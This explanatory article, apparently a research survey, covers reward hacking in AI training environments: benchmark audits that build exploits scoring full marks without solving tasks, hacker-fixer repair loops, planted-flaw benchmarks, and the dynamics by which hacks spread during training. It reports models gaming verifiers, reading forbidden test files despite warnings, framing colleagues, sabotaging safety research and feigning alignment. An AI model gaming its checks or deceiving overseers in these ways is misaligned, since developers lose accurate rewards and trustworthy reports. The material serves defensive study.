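Language models also find slightly more flaws when given guidance. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) tested two models on 169 snippets of server-configuration code. A more guided prompt raised ChatGPT's detection rate from 80% to 88% and Gemini's from 71% to 78%. These rates don't measure false alarms, which may also have risen.

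### Why automatic rules miss logic flaws

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. One of the best known, GitHub's CodeQL, uses taint analysis, as *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains. It marks data from an untrusted source, follows it through the program, and raises an alarm if it reaches a dangerous operation without passing through a check. For the inventory website, the source is the search box and the dangerous operation is the database command. Rules often include a CWE number, which developers can use to look up an explanation and a remedy.

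The same technique works for some environment flaws. In AgentBench's database tasks, the source is the model's answer and the dangerous operation runs text as Python code. BenchJack, a tool by Wang and colleagues, includes rules for detecting this pattern, a checker for container settings, and a program that maps where untrusted data goes. But the team uses them only as aids, because fixed rules cover logic errors poorly.

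A tool's rule needs a pattern that is wrong almost wherever it appears, such as running untrusted text as code. FieldWorkArena's verifier checks that the last message came from the assistant, and a chat program might correctly use the same line. The mistake is that the verifier doesn't also check what the message said, and a tool cannot detect that omission without information about what the task was meant to require.

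Running the verifier can catch some flaws that the rules miss. Wang and colleagues' checklist recommends submitting empty responses to every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw. This test would probably have exposed the flaw in FieldWorkArena, but it would not expose the one in the sorting task, because a cheating submission there has to contain the three stored answers.

### BenchJack's audit

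BenchJack combines these methods and then tries to prove its findings. It works in three stages, all carried out by an AI coding agent:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent finds the programs that run the evaluation, the scoring code and the task files, and maps the trust boundaries where the model's output reaches the verifier. This is the first half of a threat model.
2. **Flaw scan.** It goes through the eight classes of flaw in turn, cites the file and line for each finding, and records how serious the flaw is and which tasks it affects.
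3. **Exploit construction.** It builds an exploit that scores as highly as possible without solving any task, and improves it until it works.

The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, with an ordinary agent, and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. Otherwise, the auditor could alter the benchmark, which would not show what a model could do.

Requiring an exploit makes a finding easy to check. A written finding such as "the verifier trusts a file in the workspace" needs an expert to confirm it, but anyone can see that a benchmark gave full marks to a program that did no work. BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks and near-perfect scores on nine. The exception was AgentBench, which contains very different kinds of task. The exploit passed all of its database tasks but left most of the others unsolved.

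The exploits confirm only the flaws they use. The team's total of 219 also includes flaws that merely give an attacker more options, such as unnecessary internet access, and some of these may never lead to a false reward on their own.

### Patching, and why some benchmarks stayed open

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. After one round of repairs, almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the benchmarks again. The hack rate fell to less than half its original level only on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

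The team ran up to three rounds of attack and repair on those four benchmarks. The hack rate fell below 10% on all of them and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The first repair had already worked best on these benchmarks, so the result does not show that more rounds would fix the others.

The two groups differed in their original design. The repairable benchmarks tended to isolate the model well, score by fixed rules and read results in a structured format. In the others, a repair could block one exploit but leave in place the design that allowed it, such as running the model's code and the verifier in the same process. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". A threat model should therefore come before the code, when a developer can still easily move the verifier out of the workspace.

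An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the auditor may not have looked hard enough. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, suggest setting a budget for an agent told to cheat. If the agent spends, for example, $10,000 without breaking the environment, the developer treats the environment as secure enough for practical purposes. They describe this as a coarse measure, not a guarantee, but it lets a developer compare the cost of cheating with the cost of doing the task.

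### The hacker-fixer loop

A repair can also fail by rejecting good work. A verifier that refused every submission would have a hack rate of zero. Zhong and colleagues built their method, the hacker-fixer loop, with this danger in mind. It divides the work among three language-model agents:

- The *hacker* tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three tries in each round.
- The *fixer* edits the verifier so that it rejects the successful exploit. It can also decide that the hacker really did solve the task, and then leaves the verifier alone.
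- The *solver* attempts the task honestly with the edited verifier. If it fails, the system withdraws the edit and gives the fixer an account of the failure for the next round.

The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a round or the rounds run out.

Two additions help the loop find more flaws. First, the hacker can read the verifier's code, although a model in training could not. On one KernelBench task, which rewards submissions for running faster than a reference program, this led the hacker to an exploit that slowed down the reference. The hacker used the exploit successfully twice, while none of 49 attempts without access to the code found it. Second, tasks share their fixes through the pool, to which the fixers add only general repairs.

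Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stronger model had to reproduce exploits published by other researchers in one test and devise its own in another.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| KernelBench: published exploits that succeeded | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: the model's own attacks that succeeded | 76% | 0% |
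| KernelBench: honest attempts accepted | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench: published exploits that succeeded | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench: the model's own attacks that succeeded | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench: honest attempts accepted | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures come from one task, whose verifier the other tasks share, and they include a correction made after the loop had finished. To save computing time, the team had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. That solution did not use the standard way of loading custom code, which the task's instructions demonstrate, so nothing stopped the fixers from blocking that method. The final verifier rejected every honest attempt as well as every exploit. The team then had the fixer relax the excessive defences, which restored the pass rate for honest attempts to 98% while still blocking all the test exploits.

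The raw figures can be misleading. In an earlier version, the unrelaxed verifier accepted only 5% of the published exploits after five rounds, while the relaxed one accepted 41%. Much of the unrelaxed verifier's apparent strength had come from rejecting submissions whether or not they were exploits.

The zero also depends on the attacks used to measure it. The team generated the KernelBench attacks once and replayed them against each version of the verifier, so the attacker could not adapt to the new defences. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended. The result is good evidence that the repairs block known methods, but much weaker evidence that no working method remains.

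The Terminal-Bench results are probably closer to what most developers should expect, because its tasks vary more and the run included a real solver. The share of honest attempts that passed still fell by 11 percentage points. On a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a test that compared the submission's calculations with a reference. The test stopped a fake result but also rejected solutions that changed the calculation for legitimate reasons. In training, a developer has to weigh such false rejections against the exploits blocked.

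Some tasks have flaws that no edit to the verifier can fix. One Terminal-Bench task asks the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. A reviewer could have caught this on the diagram by asking what evidence of success reaches the verifier.

### Planted flaws as a test of detection

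Security researchers can measure how well a detection tool works by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. The Juliet Test Suite, which the US National Security Agency developed and NIST distributes, contains tens of thousands of small C, C++ and Java programs for this purpose. Each contains a flaw with a known CWE number, alongside corrected code that does the same job, so nobody has to judge the results. A tool scores a hit if it flags the flawed code and a false alarm if it flags the corrected code. The programs are much simpler than real software, though, so a good score on Juliet is weak evidence of how a tool will perform on a large project.

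*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) instead plants flaws in real open-source projects. Its 250 tasks cover 185 CWE types. An AI agent receives the project and a description of its threat model, but no hint about the type, number or location of the flaws. It has to block the exploits without breaking the project's existing functions, much as the hacker-fixer loop requires. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of single attempts, and 20 of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

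The class on trust boundaries and request handling was among the hardest, with a best result of 58%. Many environment flaws lie on such boundaries, but environment code differs too much from the tested code for the figure to apply. The figure also underestimates what agents can find, since an agent may find a flaw and fail to repair it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) tests models in environments that contain hacks chosen by the designer and automatically detect when a model uses one. The researchers added a simulated file system to a collection of text games. In some games it held a file with the solution, and in others it revealed a bug in the game's code. The environment recorded each hack without a human or model judge. Twelve models used a planted hack in 17% of runs on average, with rates ranging from 4% for altering an opponent's instructions to 35% for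 exploiting the bug.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) did the same for 89 realistic command-line tasks. A script copied each task's reference solution and tests into a folder named "admin" and installed monitors that recorded any access. The researchers call the method "sound but not complete". Every alarm corresponds to a real access, but the monitors miss other kinds of cheating, so the measured cheating rates are minimums.

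Not every access is clearly a hack, however. A note in the folder describes the files and their purpose but does not forbid reading them. In one run with no warning in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. In another run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents and reasoned that running the files might still be allowed. The monitor shows what the model did, but the developer needs a written rule to decide whether it was wrong.

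Warnings did not reliably prevent these accesses. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs with the ordinary prompt, in 15.9% when asked in general terms to avoid unintended solutions, and in none when the prompt ruled out solution and test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with the general warning (59.8%, up from 47.7%), and still did so in 16.3% of runs when told not to read the folder containing them. Abdelnabi and colleagues call restraints on the model's own behaviour "inner protections" and barriers in the environment "outer protections", and argue that sound evaluation needs the outer kind.

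The choice of planted flaw also affects the results, so a test with one kind of flaw is weak evidence about the others. Four of the same models cheated on 78–100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task description, but on at most 2% on another benchmark, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, agents took illegitimate routes in 57% of runs, though that figure depends on the verdicts of two language models.

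Hack-verifiable environments can also test a monitor that reads transcripts for signs of cheating, because the automatic record shows which runs the monitor should have flagged. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a related technique for ordinary benchmarks, in which a random value called a *canary* is hidden where an honest solver has no reason to look. If the value appears in a model's output, the model has accessed something it should not have.

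Neither device shows whether a reviewer would have found a flaw before training. Measuring that would take something closer to the Juliet test suite, with pairs of flawed and repaired environments and counts of the flaws found and the false alarms. Zhong and colleagues' original and patched verifiers could supply many of the pairs. The patched versions would need checking first, because some reject correct work, and a reviewer who flagged one of those would be wrongly counted as raising a false alarm.

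## What changes when the attacker is the model being trained?

If reviewers miss a flaw in an environment, the model may find it during training. Unlike an outside attacker, the model is changed by a successful exploit, and fixing the environment afterwards does not undo that change.

### The two attackers compared

| | Outside attacker | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Exist before he finds the flaw | Come partly from the flaw, because reward strengthens whatever earned it |
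| Skill | Learned elsewhere | Enough to produce the exploit occasionally, even by accident |
| Attempts | Cost him time and risk exposure | Run by the thousand at the developer's expense |
| Damage | Falls on the system and its users | Falls on the learner, which is the developer's product |
| Defender's controls | The system | The system, plus the learner's instructions, training data and updates |

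When the attacker is an outsider, a reviewer estimates its motive and resources. Those estimates mean little when the attacker is the model being trained. A failed exploit earns the same 0 reward as a failed honest attempt, so the model loses almost nothing by trying one. The reviewer instead needs to know how often an ordinary attempt would contain the exploit and how much more reward the exploit earns than honest work.

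A flaw in one environment can make a model a more capable attacker in the next. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models hacked more on exploits they had not seen, whether or not the prompt asked for hacking. Qwen models hacked more only when the prompt asked for it.

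### How fast a rare hack takes over

Suppose the learner can either attempt a task honestly or hack it. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 on average, while a hack always earns 1, a reward gap of 0.7. If *h* is the share of attempts that use the hack, the odds of the hack are *h*/(1 − *h*).

Natural policy gradient, a standard idealised update rule, multiplies each strategy's share by e^(step size × average reward) and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the hack's share by e^0.1 and the honest share by e^0.03. The rescaling affects both equally, so the odds grow by a factor of e^0.07, or about 7%. In logarithms:

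log-odds after *t* steps = starting log-odds + *t* × step size × reward gap

If a hack's log-odds rise by 0.07 per step, a hack used in 0.1% of attempts starts at ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.91 and reaches 0, where it makes up half of all attempts, after 6.91/0.07, or about 99 steps. A hack used once in a million attempts starts at −13.82 and reaches 0 after about 197 steps.

| Step | Hack that starts at 0.1% | Hack that starts at one in a million |
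|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 99 | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 97.3% | 3.5% |
| 197 | 99.9% | 49.4% |

Making the hack a thousand times rarer delays it by only 99 steps. The average reward is also little help as a warning. For the more common hack, it rises from 0.30 to 0.32 in the first 50 steps and then to 0.65 by step 99, which a developer could easily mistake for progress on the task.

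The calculation uses expected updates, as if every step averaged over infinitely many attempts. A real step samples a limited number of attempts, and training can't reinforce a hack that never appears. With 128 attempts per step, 200 steps produce 25,600 attempts, and the chance that a one-in-a-million hack appears even once is about 2.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the gap stays fixed. If honest success climbs from 30% to 90%, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the log-odds grow seven times more slowly. If the learner instead follows the ordinary gradient on the two strategies' scores, the change in log-odds is also proportional to *h*(1 − *h*), so rare hacks grow very slowly, and the hack that starts at 0.1% needs about 7,200 steps. Practical training matches neither update rule exactly, so the real speed has to be measured in experiments.

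### Hack frequency and task difficulty

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes such experiments on small models. The company, which provides model-training tools, had Llama 3.2 1B write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

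| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps to reach 50% | Average gain in log-odds per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

The simple model predicts that every word with the same reward gap will gain equally. This roughly holds for the two common words, but the rare ones grew more slowly. Sampling probably explains part of this, because "Tuesday" would appear in only about one batch in five at first. "Tuesday" also fits badly in a forest story, and the trained model ended up writing different stories to accommodate it. "Iron", "river" and "sword" became more common, and "crystal" and "lantern" became less common.

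Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to be amplified and that rarer hacks just take longer, but its evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The starting percentages for the three rarest words match one, two and three occurrences in 640 responses, so the company tested nothing much rarer than one in 640, and even those rates are uncertain.

A second set of runs varied the difficulty of the task. The prompts asked for short texts that followed rules such as "no commas" and "exactly five sentences", and the hidden reward was for the word "silver".

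| How the verifier scored the visible task | Visible reward | Steps until half the responses had the word |
|---|---|---:|
| All rules, and every one must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | Full marks from the start | 47 |
| All rules, but any one is enough | Full marks from the start | 51 |
| All rules, averaged | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven rules, averaged | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

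Hacking emerged fastest when the visible task was either too hard for the learner or already solved. In both cases the responses earned nearly the same visible reward, so most of the difference in their total reward came from the hidden word. When the learner could still improve at the task, the two rewards competed. The company gives one figure per setting, so a difference as small as 47 versus 51 means little, but the pattern is plausible and matches the role of the gap in the two-strategy model.

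Difficult tasks are common in practice. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task near that limit has an honest reward below 0.02 and a gap above 0.98.

In the same experiments, the researchers added a rule that no word may contain the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule made the visible reward harder to raise, which made hacking easier. A repair that makes honest success much rarer can give the remaining exploits a larger advantage.

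### When hacks and correct answers earn the same

In the two-strategy model, the learner can only choose between trying honestly and hacking. Suppose instead that the update acts on each response separately, and that initially 0.1% of responses are hacks, 30% are correct and the rest fail. Hacks and correct answers both earn a reward of 1, so the update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Failures disappear, but hacks stay at 0.1/30.1, or 0.33%, of rewarded responses however long training continues.

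The two versions use the same update rule and verifier, but one ends with hacking at nearly 100% and the other at a third of 1%. They differ in whether training can reinforce correct answers directly or only the effort that sometimes produces them. Real training is somewhere between the two, because all responses come from the same weights and reinforcing one changes the others.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse that middle case. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on rewards from automatic checks. Their verifier never changes and accepts every correct response, but it also accepts some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The model learns by gradient flow, meaning exact updates in infinitely small steps. They follow *q*, the share of accepted responses that are hacks, and show that *q* grows exactly when

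(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + *q* ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in which a small change to the weights most increases the probability of correct, hacked and rejected responses respectively. The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive when changes that favour correct responses over failures favour hacks even more. In the sorting task, a habit of studying the tests might make real solutions slightly more likely and stored answers much more likely. The second term, "hack bias", is never negative and increases with *q*, so hacking can reinforce its own growth.

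In simulations with a simple learner, the result depended on what share of accepted responses were hacks at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then declined, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on monitoring. Two training runs can use the same verifier, starting model and random choices, but have only correct accepted responses in one run and some hacks among them in the other. If the verifier returns the same verdicts in both, the updates and complete training records are identical. Any monitor that sees only those records must therefore classify both runs the same way, and be wrong about one. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers.

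A security team has an easier job, at least for flaws of access, because it can compare a log with a rule about who may read what. The training record contains no such rule. The proof concerns only guarantees that hold whatever "correct" might mean, so it shows that someone has to supply knowledge of the task. A reviewer who knows what sorting is, for example, can spot stored answers immediately.

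The team's remedy is to audit some accepted responses for correctness and adjust the updates accordingly. In a test with Qwen2-0.5B, the model had to replace digits in a sequence by given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying it earned the reward. The researchers first taught the model a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% failures, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds. Without the correction, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when auditors checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter.

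These figures come from a small model that the team had already taught to hack. The theory assumes exact updates, accurate audits, and a fixed verifier that never rejects correct work. Verifiers in real environments often do reject correct work, and the team's guarantee that fewer hacks mean more correct answers does not cover that case. The condition for growth describes a single moment, so hacking that is growing now may stop growing later.

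### Does training amplify hacking or inherit it?

Published experiments have reached different conclusions about how much verifier errors matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes some studies that found training robust to these errors, with any hacking already present in the starting model, and others that found training amplifies hacking.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* is evidence that training is robust to verifier errors. Its experiments on coding tasks found an average loss of under one percentage point at error rates up to 20%, although the uncertainty at 20% allows a loss of nearly three. The paper's explanation is that if the verifier flips its verdict for all attempts at a task at once, with probability *p*, the expected update is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one. At a 20% error rate, the expected update therefore has the correct direction and 60%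 of the correct size.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tests persistent errors, which are closer to real flaws. It compares two copies of a small coding model, one trained with the original tests for 250 Python tasks, about three per task, and the other with roughly a hundred generated tests per task. After 400 steps, the copy trained with the larger test set was only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks, and the study's statistical bound on the difference was 0.75 points. The weak tests inflated the reward by about eight points. Of 2,821 rewarded responses that failed the larger test set, 48% were wrong, and the rest failed because of faults in that set.

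The share of false acceptances stayed flat from the first steps, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong programs. This is good evidence that training did not introduce these errors, but only for short tasks, models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and runs of 400 steps.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) is a test environment that asks a model to combine given numbers into a target and lets it edit the file that tests the answer. Li and colleagues cite its result that training amplifies hacking when the model has seen even a trace of it beforehand. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with sums, the effect on accuracy depended on which keyword earned the reward. When it was "Certainly", the models added the word to otherwise normal working, and accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like code and invented its output, and accuracy fell almost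 to zero.

Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to two properties of the rewarded pattern: how often it appears before training, and whether the responses that contain it are better or worse than average. When those responses were worse than average, common patterns led to collapse and rare ones faded. The fading seems to contradict Prime Intellect's view that rarity gives no protection, but the reward rules differed. The hidden word in the forest stories always added reward, whereas a correct sum already earned full reward without the pattern. With a perfect verifier, the sum-solving models improved from about 0.2 to 0.9, so any advantage of the hack over solving the sums correctly would shrink quickly.

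Li and colleagues add an experiment that puts inheritance and amplification at opposite ends of one scale. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a setup small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. For each problem, the verifier always accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

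Hacks started at about 12.8% of accepted responses. When each problem had its own wrong answer, they fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, hacks ended at an average of 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. The problems share one network, so a problem that accepts the answer "13" makes "13" more likely on every problem, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely. If only one problem accepts a wrong answer, the other 63 all make that answer less likely. When each problem had its own copy of the network, sharing the wrong answer no longer made a difference.

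The average was 16.0%, but the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%, and the median run finished below its starting level. With larger update steps, hacking rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. Because the network has about 100,000 parameters and learned its wrong answers during earlier supervised training, Li and colleagues offer their explanation of the published disagreement as a hypothesis. The gaps in ordinary test suites differ from task to task, while editing the test file works on every task.

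If the explanation holds for larger models, it affects which flaws to repair first. The team compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrong answers. One removed the answer that worked on every problem, and the other removed answers that each worked on only one. Accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second, and the difference grew to 38 percentage points with larger update steps. Average reward stayed above 0.97 in every case, so it would not have revealed the problem. By this reasoning, the exploit that passed all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks is more dangerous in training than 500 separate gaps in tests, although a count of hackable tasks would be the same for both.

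### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

The damage described so far is a model that hacks the tasks it trained on, but the model may also learn to misbehave more broadly. Broad misbehaviour after narrow training is called *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told models about hacks in the prompt or through invented documents, then trained them in real coding environments that were open to hacking. Models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

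Outside researchers have since tried to reproduce the result on open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes experiments at the UK AI Security Institute on four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. The models hacked consistently when prompts described the hacks, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, the model could expand its own role by inventing a compliance violation to frame a human colleague. One Olmo run did so 71% of the time, and one GPT-OSS run never did. The largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned in one setting.

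The team compared each model with one that had the same training but no working hacks. One of these comparison models also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so hacking may not explain the whole effect. In the runs where the prompt described the hacks, the instructions also asked the model not to use them, so rewarding hacking also rewarded disobedience.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect with a single model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that only a hack could pass, and measured misbehaviour with ten scores, including the framing test. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Together, the studies suggest that hacking can spread to other behaviour and that how far it spreads depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

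### Changing the prompt instead of the environment

A developer can limit this spread without closing the loophole by telling the model that hacking is acceptable in this task, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. One of Jose and Stastny's training prompts told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still hacked, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. The usual explanation is that the prompt gives the model a reason to hack that has no bearing on its general character.

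Telling the model that it may exploit flaws in its environment is like posting a notice that invites burglars in. Such a notice would be useless against an outside attacker, whose theft is itself the harm. It can help in training because part of the harm comes from what the model concludes from its own success. It doesn't prevent the rest of the harm, which is that a model that hacks every task learns little about programming.

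The evidence for the method is mixed. Jose and Stastny note that the team at the UK institute saw no measurable benefit from it. In Prime Intellect's experiments, prompts changed how soon hacking began in unexpected ways. Without extra instructions, the 1B model began to use "silver" heavily at step 64. When told not to write about metals or metallic colours, it began at step 41, perhaps because the instruction put metals in the model's context. When given permission to optimise for any scoring pattern, the 1B model began at step 51, but the 3B model did not hack within 100 steps.

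Supplying the framing earlier, while the developer still controls the prompts, has not worked so far. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find bugs. Afterwards the model spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack in training, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents. A model's stated view of hacking is therefore a poor guide to what the model will learn from hacking.

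Inoculation also has limits that its inventors describe. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, point out that a developer has to know the unwanted behaviour before writing the prompt, and that the effect may weaken with longer training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with such prompts and found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring the misbehaviour back.

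Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirm that pattern in *Conditional misalignment*. A prompt that resembles the inoculation prompt can trigger misbehaviour even if it has the opposite meaning. They used supervised fine-tuning, and the problem shrank but did not disappear when they made the training more like reinforcement learning by using the model's own outputs or including reasoning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word to mark training conditions. Mentioning that word in a test prompt raised measured misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51, and the ordinary word "sandbox" raised it to 0.38.

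The developer can also change the reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) supplemented the verifier's reward on *Countdown-Code* with one learned from examples of good work. Under ordinary training, the model quickly began exploiting the editable test file. With the added reward, hacking stayed minimal and accuracy nearly matched that of training on a perfect verifier, even though 10% of the examples contained hacks. The method needs examples that mostly show the right behaviour, and the paper does not claim that it will always prevent hacking.

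### What a patch means after the reward

Fixing a flaw in a website stops an intruder from getting in that way again, but when a developer repairs a verifier halfway through training, the model still has the habit that the flaw rewarded.

The two-strategy model gives a rough estimate of how long the habit lasts. Suppose the hack has reached 99.9% of attempts when the developer closes the loophole. Hacks now earn 0 and honest attempts earn an average of 0.3, so the log-odds of hacking fall by only 0.03 per step. The hack took 197 steps to rise from 0.1% to 99.9% and needs about 460 to fall back to 0.1%. That estimate is optimistic because, with eight attempts per task, only about one group in 400 would contain an honest success, and the learner learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns 0.

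Further training on correct rewards can also hide the habit instead of removing it. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier every second step prevented collapse, and using it once in ten steps was enough in the milder cases. But in most runs the models kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct answers. That is harmless if the pattern is the word "Certainly", but it would be worse if the pattern were a change to the test settings, which would not show up in the accuracy figures.

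Dubiński and colleagues tried the corresponding repair for broader misbehaviour. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models passed the usual tests, so a developer who tested only ordinary conversation would think the repair had worked. But they could still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the coding data. Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar effect. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers as a Python string.

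*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that exploits a model learned in four small test environments also spread to other models trained on its outputs. In several cases, the exploits were more persistent when a model had learned them through its own rewards than when it had copied them.

Cleaning up after a breach is therefore a better comparison than installing a patch. A company that finds an intruder closes the hole, restores its systems from a backup made before the break-in, and checks what else the intruder could reach. Similarly, the developer would repair the environment, return to a copy of the model saved before the hack spread, and look for other models trained on the hacked model's outputs. Average reward barely moves while the hack is rare, so to find the right copy, the developer needs to have kept the model's old attempts and has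 to search them for the exploit.

### How much of the security method survives

Environment review remains just as useful, because a learner can't receive reward for an exploit that the environment makes impossible, so training never reinforces it. Jose and Stastny also trained their model in a version of the environment without the loopholes, and its misalignment stayed low without any change to the prompts. In the two-strategy model, a repair before training removes the reward gap while the hack's share is still tiny, which is far easier than removing it once that share has reached 99.9%.

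Review before training can also predict which tasks will reward wrong code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and flagged tasks where a solution passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. These were largely the tasks where training later rewarded wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). Testing a system before release is ordinary security practice, but here the tester is the future attacker's own untrained version.

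Sampling a few attempts can miss rare hacks. If a hack occurs once in a thousand attempts, a sample of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including it, while a training run of 12,800 attempts would include it about 13 times. Reviewers therefore also need an agent that deliberately searches for exploits, like the hacker in the hacker-fixer loop. It can find in a few tries an exploit that the learner would find by chance only after thousands.

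## How should the severity of an environment flaw be scored?

A team with hundreds of flawed tasks can't repair them all before training, so it must choose which to repair first. Security teams use severity scores for this kind of decision. The best-known scoring system, CVSS, rates the SWE-bench container flaw "Medium", although one small file exploits it on every task. A score for training needs five quantities that CVSS omits or barely covers. Reviewers can already measure three of them reasonably well.

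### What CVSS measures

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. An analyst chooses a value for each of eight *base metrics*. Each value has a fixed weight, and a formula combines the weights into a score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* defines the metrics as follows.

| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
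|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
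| Scope | Whether the damage reaches parts under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed; this selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (three metrics) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If the scope changes, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50.

Integrity means that information is trustworthy, so it is the metric closest to an accurate reward. Analysts score the reasonable worst case and assume that the attacker has already found the vulnerability. That assumption is reasonable for a published vulnerability, because anyone can read about it, but it omits one of the main questions about a learner, which is how likely it is to find the exploit.

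### The version 3.1 formula

The formula first combines the three kinds of damage into an impact sub-score (ISS), where C, I and A are the weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The rest depends on whether the scope changes:

- **Exploitability:** 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- **Impact, scope unchanged:** 6.42 × ISS
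- **Impact, if the scope changes:** a − b, where a = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) and b = 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15
- **Base score, scope unchanged:** impact + exploitability
- **Base score, scope changed:** 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

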